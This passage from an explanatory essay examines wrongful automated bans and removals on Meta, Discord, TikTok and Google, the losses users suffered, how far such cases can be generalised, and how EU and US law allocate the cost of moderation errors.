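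Instagram decided against him three times out of four. If he broke no rule, all three of those decisions were wrong, including the one that a person reportedly made. Meta did not tell any of the users in the BBC's report which post had broken the rules, so nobody outside the company can tell what the system reacted to. A 21-year-old woman in Texas could only guess that the cause was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops.

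Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office. Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC asked about them, which suggests that its ordinary appeals process had failed to correct mistakes. But it may have restored some accounts just to avoid bad publicity, so these reversals are weaker evidence of error than an independent reviewer's decision would be.

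The complaints continued in 2026. Dotekomanie, a Czech technology site, describes a couple whose English-teaching business had almost a million followers. In March, Meta told them it was deleting their Facebook and Instagram accounts for breaking its fraud rules. They lost their appeal, and Meta then said that no further review was possible. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for more openness and human review of blocked accounts.

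That same month, Meta said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but many users describe something different. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments when it first examined an account ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), which the Board published in June, reports that many commenters said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything of the kind. Others said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

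A careful human reviewer could hardly decide an appeal within moments. Meta's statement could still be true if software handles an early stage of the appeal and a person decides only the last one, or if the comments describe appeals from before March. The Board calls the comments anecdotal. Its rules don't let it take appeals from banned users, so it did not investigate whether those bans were justified.

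The Board found that the ban it did examine was correct because the account had threatened a journalist. But it criticised Meta's wider approach and set out principles for all platforms. One is that an appeal is ineffective if the platform runs the same case through the same automated process. The Board therefore wants users to be able to add new information by giving written reasons. It accepts a role for AI in appeals but wants platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially when a single violation can end an account. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta.

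### Discord's bans before review

Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded images with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. This can catch altered copies, but it also flags innocent images. Discord intended to pause the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the flagged image. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), a software fault banned the account instead and stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically.

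Discord's mistaken bans began in May 2026 and continued until July. In early July, users noticed that Discord was banning people for pictures with square grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes Discord's chief technology officer, who counted about 200 bans over grid-like images and about 8,000 more over other harmless images. Users probably spotted the smaller group first because its images had something obvious in common, and without those bans the larger group might have gone unnoticed for longer.

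Discord said that an employee always reviews flagged content before the company takes any action. But in these cases the ban came before anyone reviewed the flagged chessboards, so the decision was fully automated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reports that the fault kept accounts banned even after Discord had cleared them.

Discord could have found this fault by searching each day for accounts that were still banned after a reviewer had cleared the image. Testing the accuracy of the matching software or the reviewers would not have revealed it. The company admitted it should have caught the problem sooner. It said it had restored all the accounts, but a note that users attached to its statement on X disputes this.

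### A removed video about misinformation

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, posted a TikTok video in which one of its fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed the video for "violent and criminal behaviour" and gave the account a strike. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), TikTok told the charity that automated systems had identified the alleged violation.

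Full Fact appealed and lost. TikTok lifted the strike after the charity completed a quiz about the platform's rules, but left the video offline. Full Fact published its account of the case on 2 April. By 7 April, TikTok had restored the video and confirmed a moderation error.

Full Fact suspects that the system reacted to keywords or themes without identifying the video's purpose. This is plausible, since a video about war misinformation shares much of its vocabulary with one that promotes war. Full Fact also argues that such judgements require human moderators, but the case is weak support for this because a person may have wrongly rejected its appeal. Full Fact doesn't know whether that happened.

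The charity also cites TikTok's claim that it removes 99.3% of violating content, but that figure measures recall, which wrongful removals like this one don't affect.

### What people lost

The losses ranged from a few days of missing views to more than ten years of personal records.

| Who | What they lost | What the company restored |
|---|---|---|
| Father in San Francisco (Google) | More than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs, his phone number, and access to other websites that sent security codes to it; police searched his data | Nothing |
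| Father in Houston (Google) | A ten-year-old account; his mortgage broker became suspicious when he changed email address; police questioned him | Nothing |
| Former teacher in London (Instagram, Facebook) | Contact with other people; he feared that police would come to his door | Facebook only |
| Owner of a Dutch dress shop (Instagram) | More than 5,000 followers, and clients | The shop's account, after the BBC asked |
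| Couple with a teaching business (Facebook, Instagram) | An audience of almost a million | Nothing, when Dotekomanie reported the case |
| Man with advanced lung cancer (Facebook) | Twelve days without his patient support groups | His account |
| More than 8,000 Discord users | Their accounts, in some cases possibly for weeks | All accounts, according to Discord |
| Full Fact (TikTok) | Viewers while the video was offline | The video and the account's good standing |

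In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell describes similar losses among the users who write to him as a member of the Oversight Board. Some lose their livelihoods, and others lose touch with family or lose access to their old photographs and messages.

Restoring an account repairs only part of the harm. The dress shop got its followers back but not the sales it had missed. A false accusation of child abuse can also do damage even if nobody else hears of it. The woman in Texas wanted to work as a lawyer in juvenile justice, and the American television report 7 on Your Side Investigates features a children's intensive-care nurse whom Instagram accused of the same offence. Such an accusation could end a career in either field.

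A platform can reduce these losses without becoming more accurate. Suppose a permanent ban of an innocent user is 99 times as bad as failing to act against a guilty one, while a short freeze on posting is only four times as bad. The threshold formula then gives a minimum probability of guilt of 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99, for the ban and 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, for the freeze. The platform could freeze an account at 0.8, hear the user's explanation, and ban only if the probability reached 0.99. During the freeze, the user could still read old messages and save family photographs.

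Meta told the Oversight Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. The Board suggests making an account read-only for a set period. Discord's planned pause on uploads was a similar temporary restriction, and would have inconvenienced users very little if the software had worked.

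### Threats and abuse that stayed online

People also suffer when a platform fails to act. The account in the Oversight Board's case had more than 70,000 followers and twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta did not promptly review either post. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and Meta removed a third post that called her a "whore". It identified the two threats and banned the account only after a second internal review.

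The journalist told the Board that the account holder had also stalked her in person and that his followers had sent her many threats. She took security measures that restricted her work and private life. Meta had already punished the account ten times in the previous year, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. The Board notes that someone without her connections would have had no recourse. Similarly, some wrongly banned users got their accounts back only after a journalist contacted Meta for them.

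Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 advertisements containing such imagery on Facebook and Instagram. Most used a photograph of a child altered with AI to make the child appear to perform a sex act, and several of the photographs showed real children. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), the advertisements reached more than 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after the Tech Transparency Project alerted it.

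Newly altered images are hard to catch by matching them against known images, so finding them requires a classifier like the one that flagged Mark's photographs. If Google had turned off its classifier to protect parents, it would also have stopped finding some abused children. A better remedy would be to keep the classifier, block the suspect image, and give the parent a real chance to explain before closing the account.

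Platforms miss some violations because no one reviews the reports. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) reports that Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or 7.5% of the total. In 20 cases, Instagram said it lacked the capacity to review the report. The ADL chose the items itself, and Meta had relaxed its rules the year before, so some of the material may have been allowed and the 7.5% is not an estimate of how much rule-breaking content Instagram catches. The 20 unreviewed reports are still an argument for automation, since even an imperfect AI reviewer would have examined them.

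### How far the cases can be generalised

One good case report is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, however rare the event is. Discord's explanation shows that its software could ban people before an employee had checked the image, whatever the company's rules required. Google's treatment of Mark shows that human review and an appeal can both leave a serious accusation in place after police have rejected it.

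Case reports are much weaker evidence that AI is to blame. Many of the people Meta banned believe that AI made the decision and rejected their appeal, but they can't see how the decisions were made. A person reportedly confirmed the London teacher's ban, and human moderators at Google accepted the classifier's assessment of the medical photographs. The reports also don't show whether people would have done better, because they don't include human moderators' decisions on similar accounts made without seeing a machine's assessment.

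The number of complaints, like the number of appeals, is a poor guide to the error rate, because nobody knows what share of wrongly banned people contact a journalist. The BBC heard from more than 500 people, and Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments or images involving children. If all 500 complaints concerned those removals and were justified, they would account for 0.08% of them. But if one in 100 wrongly banned people contacted the BBC, about 50,000 of the removals, or 8%, were mistakes.

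The same caution applies to figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. News reports have compared its count of 210 account removals and restrictions on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 with 657 in the first half of 2026. Arab48 attributes all 657 to Meta, but according to Infobae, they came from all platforms in 44 countries, and only 514 involved Meta. The monthly number for Meta therefore rose about fivefold, from 17.5 to 86. Using 657 would overstate this as a sixfold rise.

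A fivefold increase is still large, and it fits the view that Meta began to remove more accounts. It could also mean that more people had heard of Repro Uncensored. The group collects cases through an online form, so publicity about bans can raise the count even if the number of bans stays the same. One campaign can also add many cases at once. Since late August 2026, the group has documented about 100 cases involving coordinated copyright complaints against Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations. In such cases, the people who file false complaints may be more to blame than the platform's software.

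Some of the removals may have been lawful or correct. Meta says that most of its account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. Infobae notes that the count doesn't establish that each decision was a mistake or that AI made it. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, the group could document a reply in only 98, and it doesn't know whether a person wrote any of them. Meta may have replied to some of the other 198 users, but the missing records are a good reason to ask Meta how many appeals it answers.

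A review of every case in a defined group is much more informative than a collection of complaints, because the total is known and the review gives some idea of how often the matches were right. EFF cites figures from LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 after matching files in them to known child abuse material. Human reviewers confirmed such material in 31 of the accounts, or 41%. The sample is small and comes from one company, and an unconfirmed case isn't necessarily an innocent one.

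The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule that allows a ban for a single violation, broken down by region and language. The figures it asks for don't include how many of those bans are later reversed. Without that number, outsiders could see, for example, that a platform had banned 50,000 people for child exploitation, but not whether it had reversed 50 of those bans or 5,000.

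## Who pays for errors under the law

A user who loses an account by mistake bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. European law gives users several ways to challenge a decision and sometimes lets them claim compensation, while American law protects platforms from most such claims. These rules also affect moderation, because a company that pays for only one kind of mistake has a reason to set its thresholds to avoid that kind.

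### Where the costs fall by default

| | After a wrongful removal | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the post | Loses an audience, income or records, and spends time on appeals | Usually loses nothing |
| Victim of the post | Loses nothing | Suffers the abuse or fraud, and spends time reporting it |
| Audience | Never sees a lawful post | Sees abuse or believes a falsehood |
| Platform | Handles a complaint and may lose a user | May lose advertisers, or pay a fine if the law punishes misses |
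| Outside reviewer | Spends staff time on the dispute | Spends staff time on the dispute |

The audience is in the weakest position after a wrongful removal, because people can't complain about a post they don't know existed. Outside reviewers such as Appeals Centre Europe need someone to pay for their time, including time spent on ineligible disputes. Anews reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes between April and September 2026, of which just over 19,000 were eligible.

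A platform can even profit when it fails to catch a scam ad. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked for comments on possible new rules about scam advertising. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation*, the agency is concerned that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of promoting fraudulent ads. According to one report the agency cited, platforms had removed an average of 151 ads per scam advertiser, so removals evidently did not stop the advertisers from coming back.

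### When the law punishes only misses

Suppose a platform expects to pay €49 in fines for each illegal post it misses, but only €1 in complaint handling for each lawful post it removes. Its own costs are lowest if it removes every post whose probability of being illegal is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Take 100 posts that each have a 5% chance of being illegal. Removing them costs the platform about €95 and leaving them up costs about €245, so it removes them all. If each mistake of either kind does €10 of harm to somebody, removing the posts causes €950 of harm, while leaving them up would have caused €50.

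A more accurate classifier would reduce the number of doubtful posts, but the platform would still have no reason to leave the remaining ones online. The EU Court of Justice recognised this danger in Poland's case about upload filters, and upheld the law only because it protected lawful uploads.

Something similar seems to have happened after the United States passed FOSTA-SESTA in 2018, which made platforms liable for promoting or facilitating prostitution. Thakker (2026) writes in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry* that several websites responded by banning sex workers, who reported losing income and the communities where they shared resources. These reports don't measure how many lawful posts disappeared, but they fit the calculation. A law that punished only wrongful removals would instead give platforms a reason to leave threats and scams online.

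### The steps open to a user in the EU

A platform first owes the user a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. The platform must say what it restricted and for how long, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether software detected the content or helped make the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must send the statement without being asked. A user who doesn't know about a restriction can't take any of the later steps.

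Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too, so the procedure covers content wrongly left up as well as content wrongly removed. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decision and bars the platform from making it solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how much of the work a person must do. A moderator who confirms an AI's recommendation every five seconds might satisfy the wording but would hardly serve its purpose. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

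Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, which can charge the user no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Platforms therefore bear most of the cost of outside review, though the body's decisions don't bind them. These bodies also have a financial interest in attracting disputes, and users may prefer a body that often finds in their favour. Certification is supposed to guard against this by requiring independence.

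Article 54 of the DSA provides a right to compensation for "any damage or loss" that a platform causes by breaching its duties under the Act (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). An earlier draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), covered only "direct" damage or loss. The broader wording should help a shop owner who claims for sales she missed during a ban.

To claim compensation under Article 54, a user still has to prove that the platform's failure caused the damage, as Il Sole 24 Ore points out. According to Reed Smith's *Compensation claims under the Digital Services Act*, the right to compensation belongs to "recipients of the service", meaning people or companies that use it, so someone who doesn't use the platform may have no claim if a post there defames them. The DSA also doesn't forbid mistakes as such. If a platform explains a removal properly, hears the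 complaint diligently and still gets the answer wrong, it may have breached no duty, and the user would bear the loss.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, separately gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A permanent ban from an account that provides someone's income probably affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but the removal of one comment may not.

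### What Danny Mekić and X had to prove

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, posted a link on X to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software reacted to the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his account. He no longer appeared in search results or suggestions, or in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out from other users. X lifted it on 16 October after a review, again without telling him.

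Mekić brought two cases without a lawyer. In the data protection case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 4 July 2024 that X had to answer his request for his data. The next day, it ruled largely in his favour again in a small claims case about his contract and the DSA (Amsterdam District Court, 2024). The table combines the main disputes in the two cases.

| Question | Who had to show it | Result |
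|---|---|---|
| Did X restrict the account? | Mekić | X admitted it |
| Was the restriction justified? | X | X had already concluded that the post broke no rule |
| Had X sent him an explanation in November 2023? | X | X couldn't prove that he received the email, which was too vague anyway |
| Was it disproportionate to expect X to explain such restrictions? | X | X pointed to the size of its platform, which the court rejected |
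| Could he reach X effectively? | X, after he gave examples of failed attempts | X showed little more than a help page and an email address |
| Would his data reveal trade secrets? | X | X's claim was too general |
| Had X reported him to an American child protection centre? | Mekić | A post by Elon Musk, X's owner, was not enough evidence |
| How much had he lost? | Mekić | X didn't dispute his figure |

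X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had chosen the software's settings. The court disagreed, holding that human involvement requires someone to review the restriction, consider all the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. This matches the distinction between overseeing a system and reviewing a decision. A reviewer who can only confirm what the software did would not meet the court's standard.

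The court found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly because he used his account professionally, and because a report linking him to child abuse could have had serious consequences, such as being refused entry to the United States. It counted these possible consequences even though he hadn't shown that X had reported him. But it did not object to X restricting the account while it investigated. It faulted X for not informing him, so Article 22 gave Mekić a right to an explanation but didn't require X to have a person review the restriction before imposing it.

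His compensation was $1.87, about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription. X also had to pay €162.43 in costs in the small claims case and €456.81 in the other, and to give him a proper point of contact. He received nothing for his time or for being suspected of child abuse, but he hadn't claimed compensation for either. If X had made the same mistake with 10,000 paying users and all of them had sued, the subscription refunds would have totaled only $18,700.

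Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes the $1.87 as the first award of damages under the DSA, to his knowledge. But the court based the award on breach of contract, after finding that the terms letting X withdraw paid services for any reason were unfair to consumers. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that the court declared a violation of Article 17. The court did find a violation in its reasoning, but it refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from X's earlier silence. The case therefore doesn't establish how much compensation a breach of Article 17 warrants, or whether a user who doesn't pay for an account can recover anything.

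It was also an unusually easy case to prove, because anyone can search for a name and see that an account is missing. Leerssen notes that users may struggle to prove subtler restrictions, such as a recommendation system showing their posts to fewer people, and that auditors and regulators may have to detect these.

### Enforcement by late 2026

A penalty is a weak deterrent when it depends on one person's willingness to pursue a large company. Mekić won his case against X but still did not get his data. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X offered him some of it in August 2024 if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. The court found that X could have complied but had chosen not to, and kept the penalty.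 Six months of delay at that rate would cost X about €730,000, but Mekić had told X that he wouldn't collect the money for the time being.

By April 2026, he had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal then read X's unredacted moderation notes and checked each passage that X wanted to hide. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X had to show a concrete risk for each passage and mostly failed. X could withhold only employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since those times could help bots learn how fast its systems respond. Platforms often argue that revealing how moderation works would help people evade it. The ruling suggests that they have to support this argument item by item.

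The Dutch government left it to Mekić to get the judgment carried out. In June 2026, the state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the parties themselves must see that a civil judgment is carried out. Members of parliament had also asked about a Dutch regulator that rejected Mekić's request for enforcement, partly because he was already suing. Van Bruggen replied that the regulator may consider a pending lawsuit when it sets its priorities. A user who sues may therefore make the regulator less likely to act.

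Campaign groups can spread the cost of a lawsuit over many users. In October 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a case against Meta over how hard it was to find and keep a feed that isn't based on profiling. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that Meta appealed but changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026. The case concerned feed settings rather than wrongful removals, but it shows that one lawsuit can change a service for a whole country.

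Some individual awards are much larger than $1.87. Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian politician, won €27,279.03 from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions on his visibility, according to Leerssen. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* explains that the court in Ghent based its decision on the GDPR and found that Meta had not told him about the automated decisions, their logic or their likely consequences. The two awards are a poor guide to what an ordinary user could expect, because the amounts are so far apart and the legal basis and claimed losses were different.

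### The United States

American law protects platforms from lawsuits over both kinds of mistake. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a platform leaves up a defamatory post, the victim usually has to sue the author. Another part of Section 230 protects a platform that removes material it considers objectionable, as long as it acts in good faith. Courts have often applied the publisher rule to removals too, and then the platform doesn't have to show good faith.

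An American user in Mekić's position would have no general federal right to a statement of reasons and would probably lose a claim over the restriction. The usual argument for shielding platforms from liability is that they would otherwise face lawsuits over millions of decisions, and might either remove anything controversial or stop moderating. The objection is that the people harmed then bear the losses. Since platforms face little liability for either kind of mistake, advertisers, users and the platforms' own views influence the threshold more than the law does.

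The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can take action against a platform that doesn't comply. The Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if publishing it turns out to have been lawful. According to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the Act has been in full effect since 19 May 2026.

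A mistaken removal costs the platform almost nothing, but a missed deadline may bring a penalty, so the cheapest policy is to remove nearly everything people report. Thakker points out that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify requests, so a third party could use removal requests to damage a sex worker's business. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the removal.

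A very low threshold can still be right for these images. Each further viewing harms the victim, while taking a lawful image offline for a few days usually does little harm. If missing an unlawful image is 99 times as bad as removing a lawful one, the platform should remove an image once the probability that it is unlawful reaches 1%. This argument supports quick removal, but not making mistaken removals permanent. Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and added a right to contest the removal afterwards.

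The Act also leaves some of the work to victims. Thakker notes that AI can produce thousands of altered versions of an image and that software that looks for exact matches won't recognise them, so a victim may have to report each version separately.

On 20 May 2026, the FTC announced warning letters about the Act to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. Its September notice on scam advertising also invited comments on Section 230. Any new rule on such advertising would require a long procedure, so American platforms still faced little legal risk from either kind of mistake outside a few areas such as intimate images, copyright and sex trafficking.

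### Making the deployer pay

Lawmakers could require a platform to pay a fixed sum for every wrongful removal or ban, much as airlines in the EU owe passengers fixed sums for long delays. Users wouldn't have to prove a loss or hire a lawyer. Platforms in the EU have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since the DSA took effect, so €2 for each would have cost them about €100 million. But if a platform had to pay only when it reversed its own decision, it would have a reason to reject complaints. Some users would also post borderline material in the hope of being paid, and €2 would be far too little for a shop that lost a month of sales.

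Automatic compensation also makes wrongful removals more expensive, which can lead platforms to miss more violations. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform €1 and a missed violation costs it €9, so it removes any post with more than a 10% chance of breaking a rule. A payment of €2 raises the cost of a wrongful removal to €3 and the threshold to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Out of 100 posts with a 20% chance of breaking a rule, the platform would now leave up 80 lawful posts and 20 violations that it used to remove. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this is a large improvement. If the violations are threats, and missing one is nine times as bad as removing a lawful post, the payment prevents 80 units of harm and causes 180. Compensation would therefore be easier to defend for account bans, where the platform can freeze the account while it investigates, than for urgent removals.

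A court could instead hold a platform liable only if its error rate was unreasonable. American judges sometimes call a company careless if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Suppose a platform skipped a €200,000 test of its classifier in Arabic that would have prevented 50,000 wrongful removals, each doing €10 of harm. That would be unreasonable, because the test would have prevented €500,000 of harm. Unlike automatic compensation, this rule leaves users to bear the cost of mistakes that a careful platform makes anyway.

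Users would also find it nearly impossible to prove the error rate, because the platform has the data. A court could require the platform to substantiate its own claims, as the Amsterdam courts did with X. A court would find it harder to prevent a platform from lowering its Arabic error rate by no longer enforcing its rules in Arabic, which would leave the targets of Arabic threats unprotected. The court would also have to examine violations the system missed, and the platform might have replaced the model by the time the court ruled.

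A right to human review on appeal need not cost much. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each appeal, an appeal costs €5. If users appeal 3% of removals, that adds 15 cents to the average removal, which should have little effect on how much a platform leaves online. A more serious objection is that reviewers may just confirm the software's decision, as Google's apparently did with the medical photographs. Lawmakers could adopt the Amsterdam court's definition and require a reviewer who sees all the relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. They could also let users choose an AI review when they want a quicker answer, since people are not always more accurate.

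Regulators could also fine platforms whose removals fall below a set precision in an independent audit. This would avoid relying on users to complain, but precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the system. If the required precision were 80%, a forum with well-behaved users could be fined while one full of abuse was not, even though both used the same system. A platform could also avoid the fine by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving the rest up.

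It would be better to base penalties on a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. The auditor could estimate how many posts the platform wrongly removed and how many harmful ones it missed, and the regulator could charge the platform for each error according to the harm it does. If the charges matched the harms, the cheapest threshold for the platform would also be the least harmful one for everyone else. Regulators would have to decide in public how much worse a wrongful ban is than a missed threat, and many would probably prefer to leave that decision to the companies.
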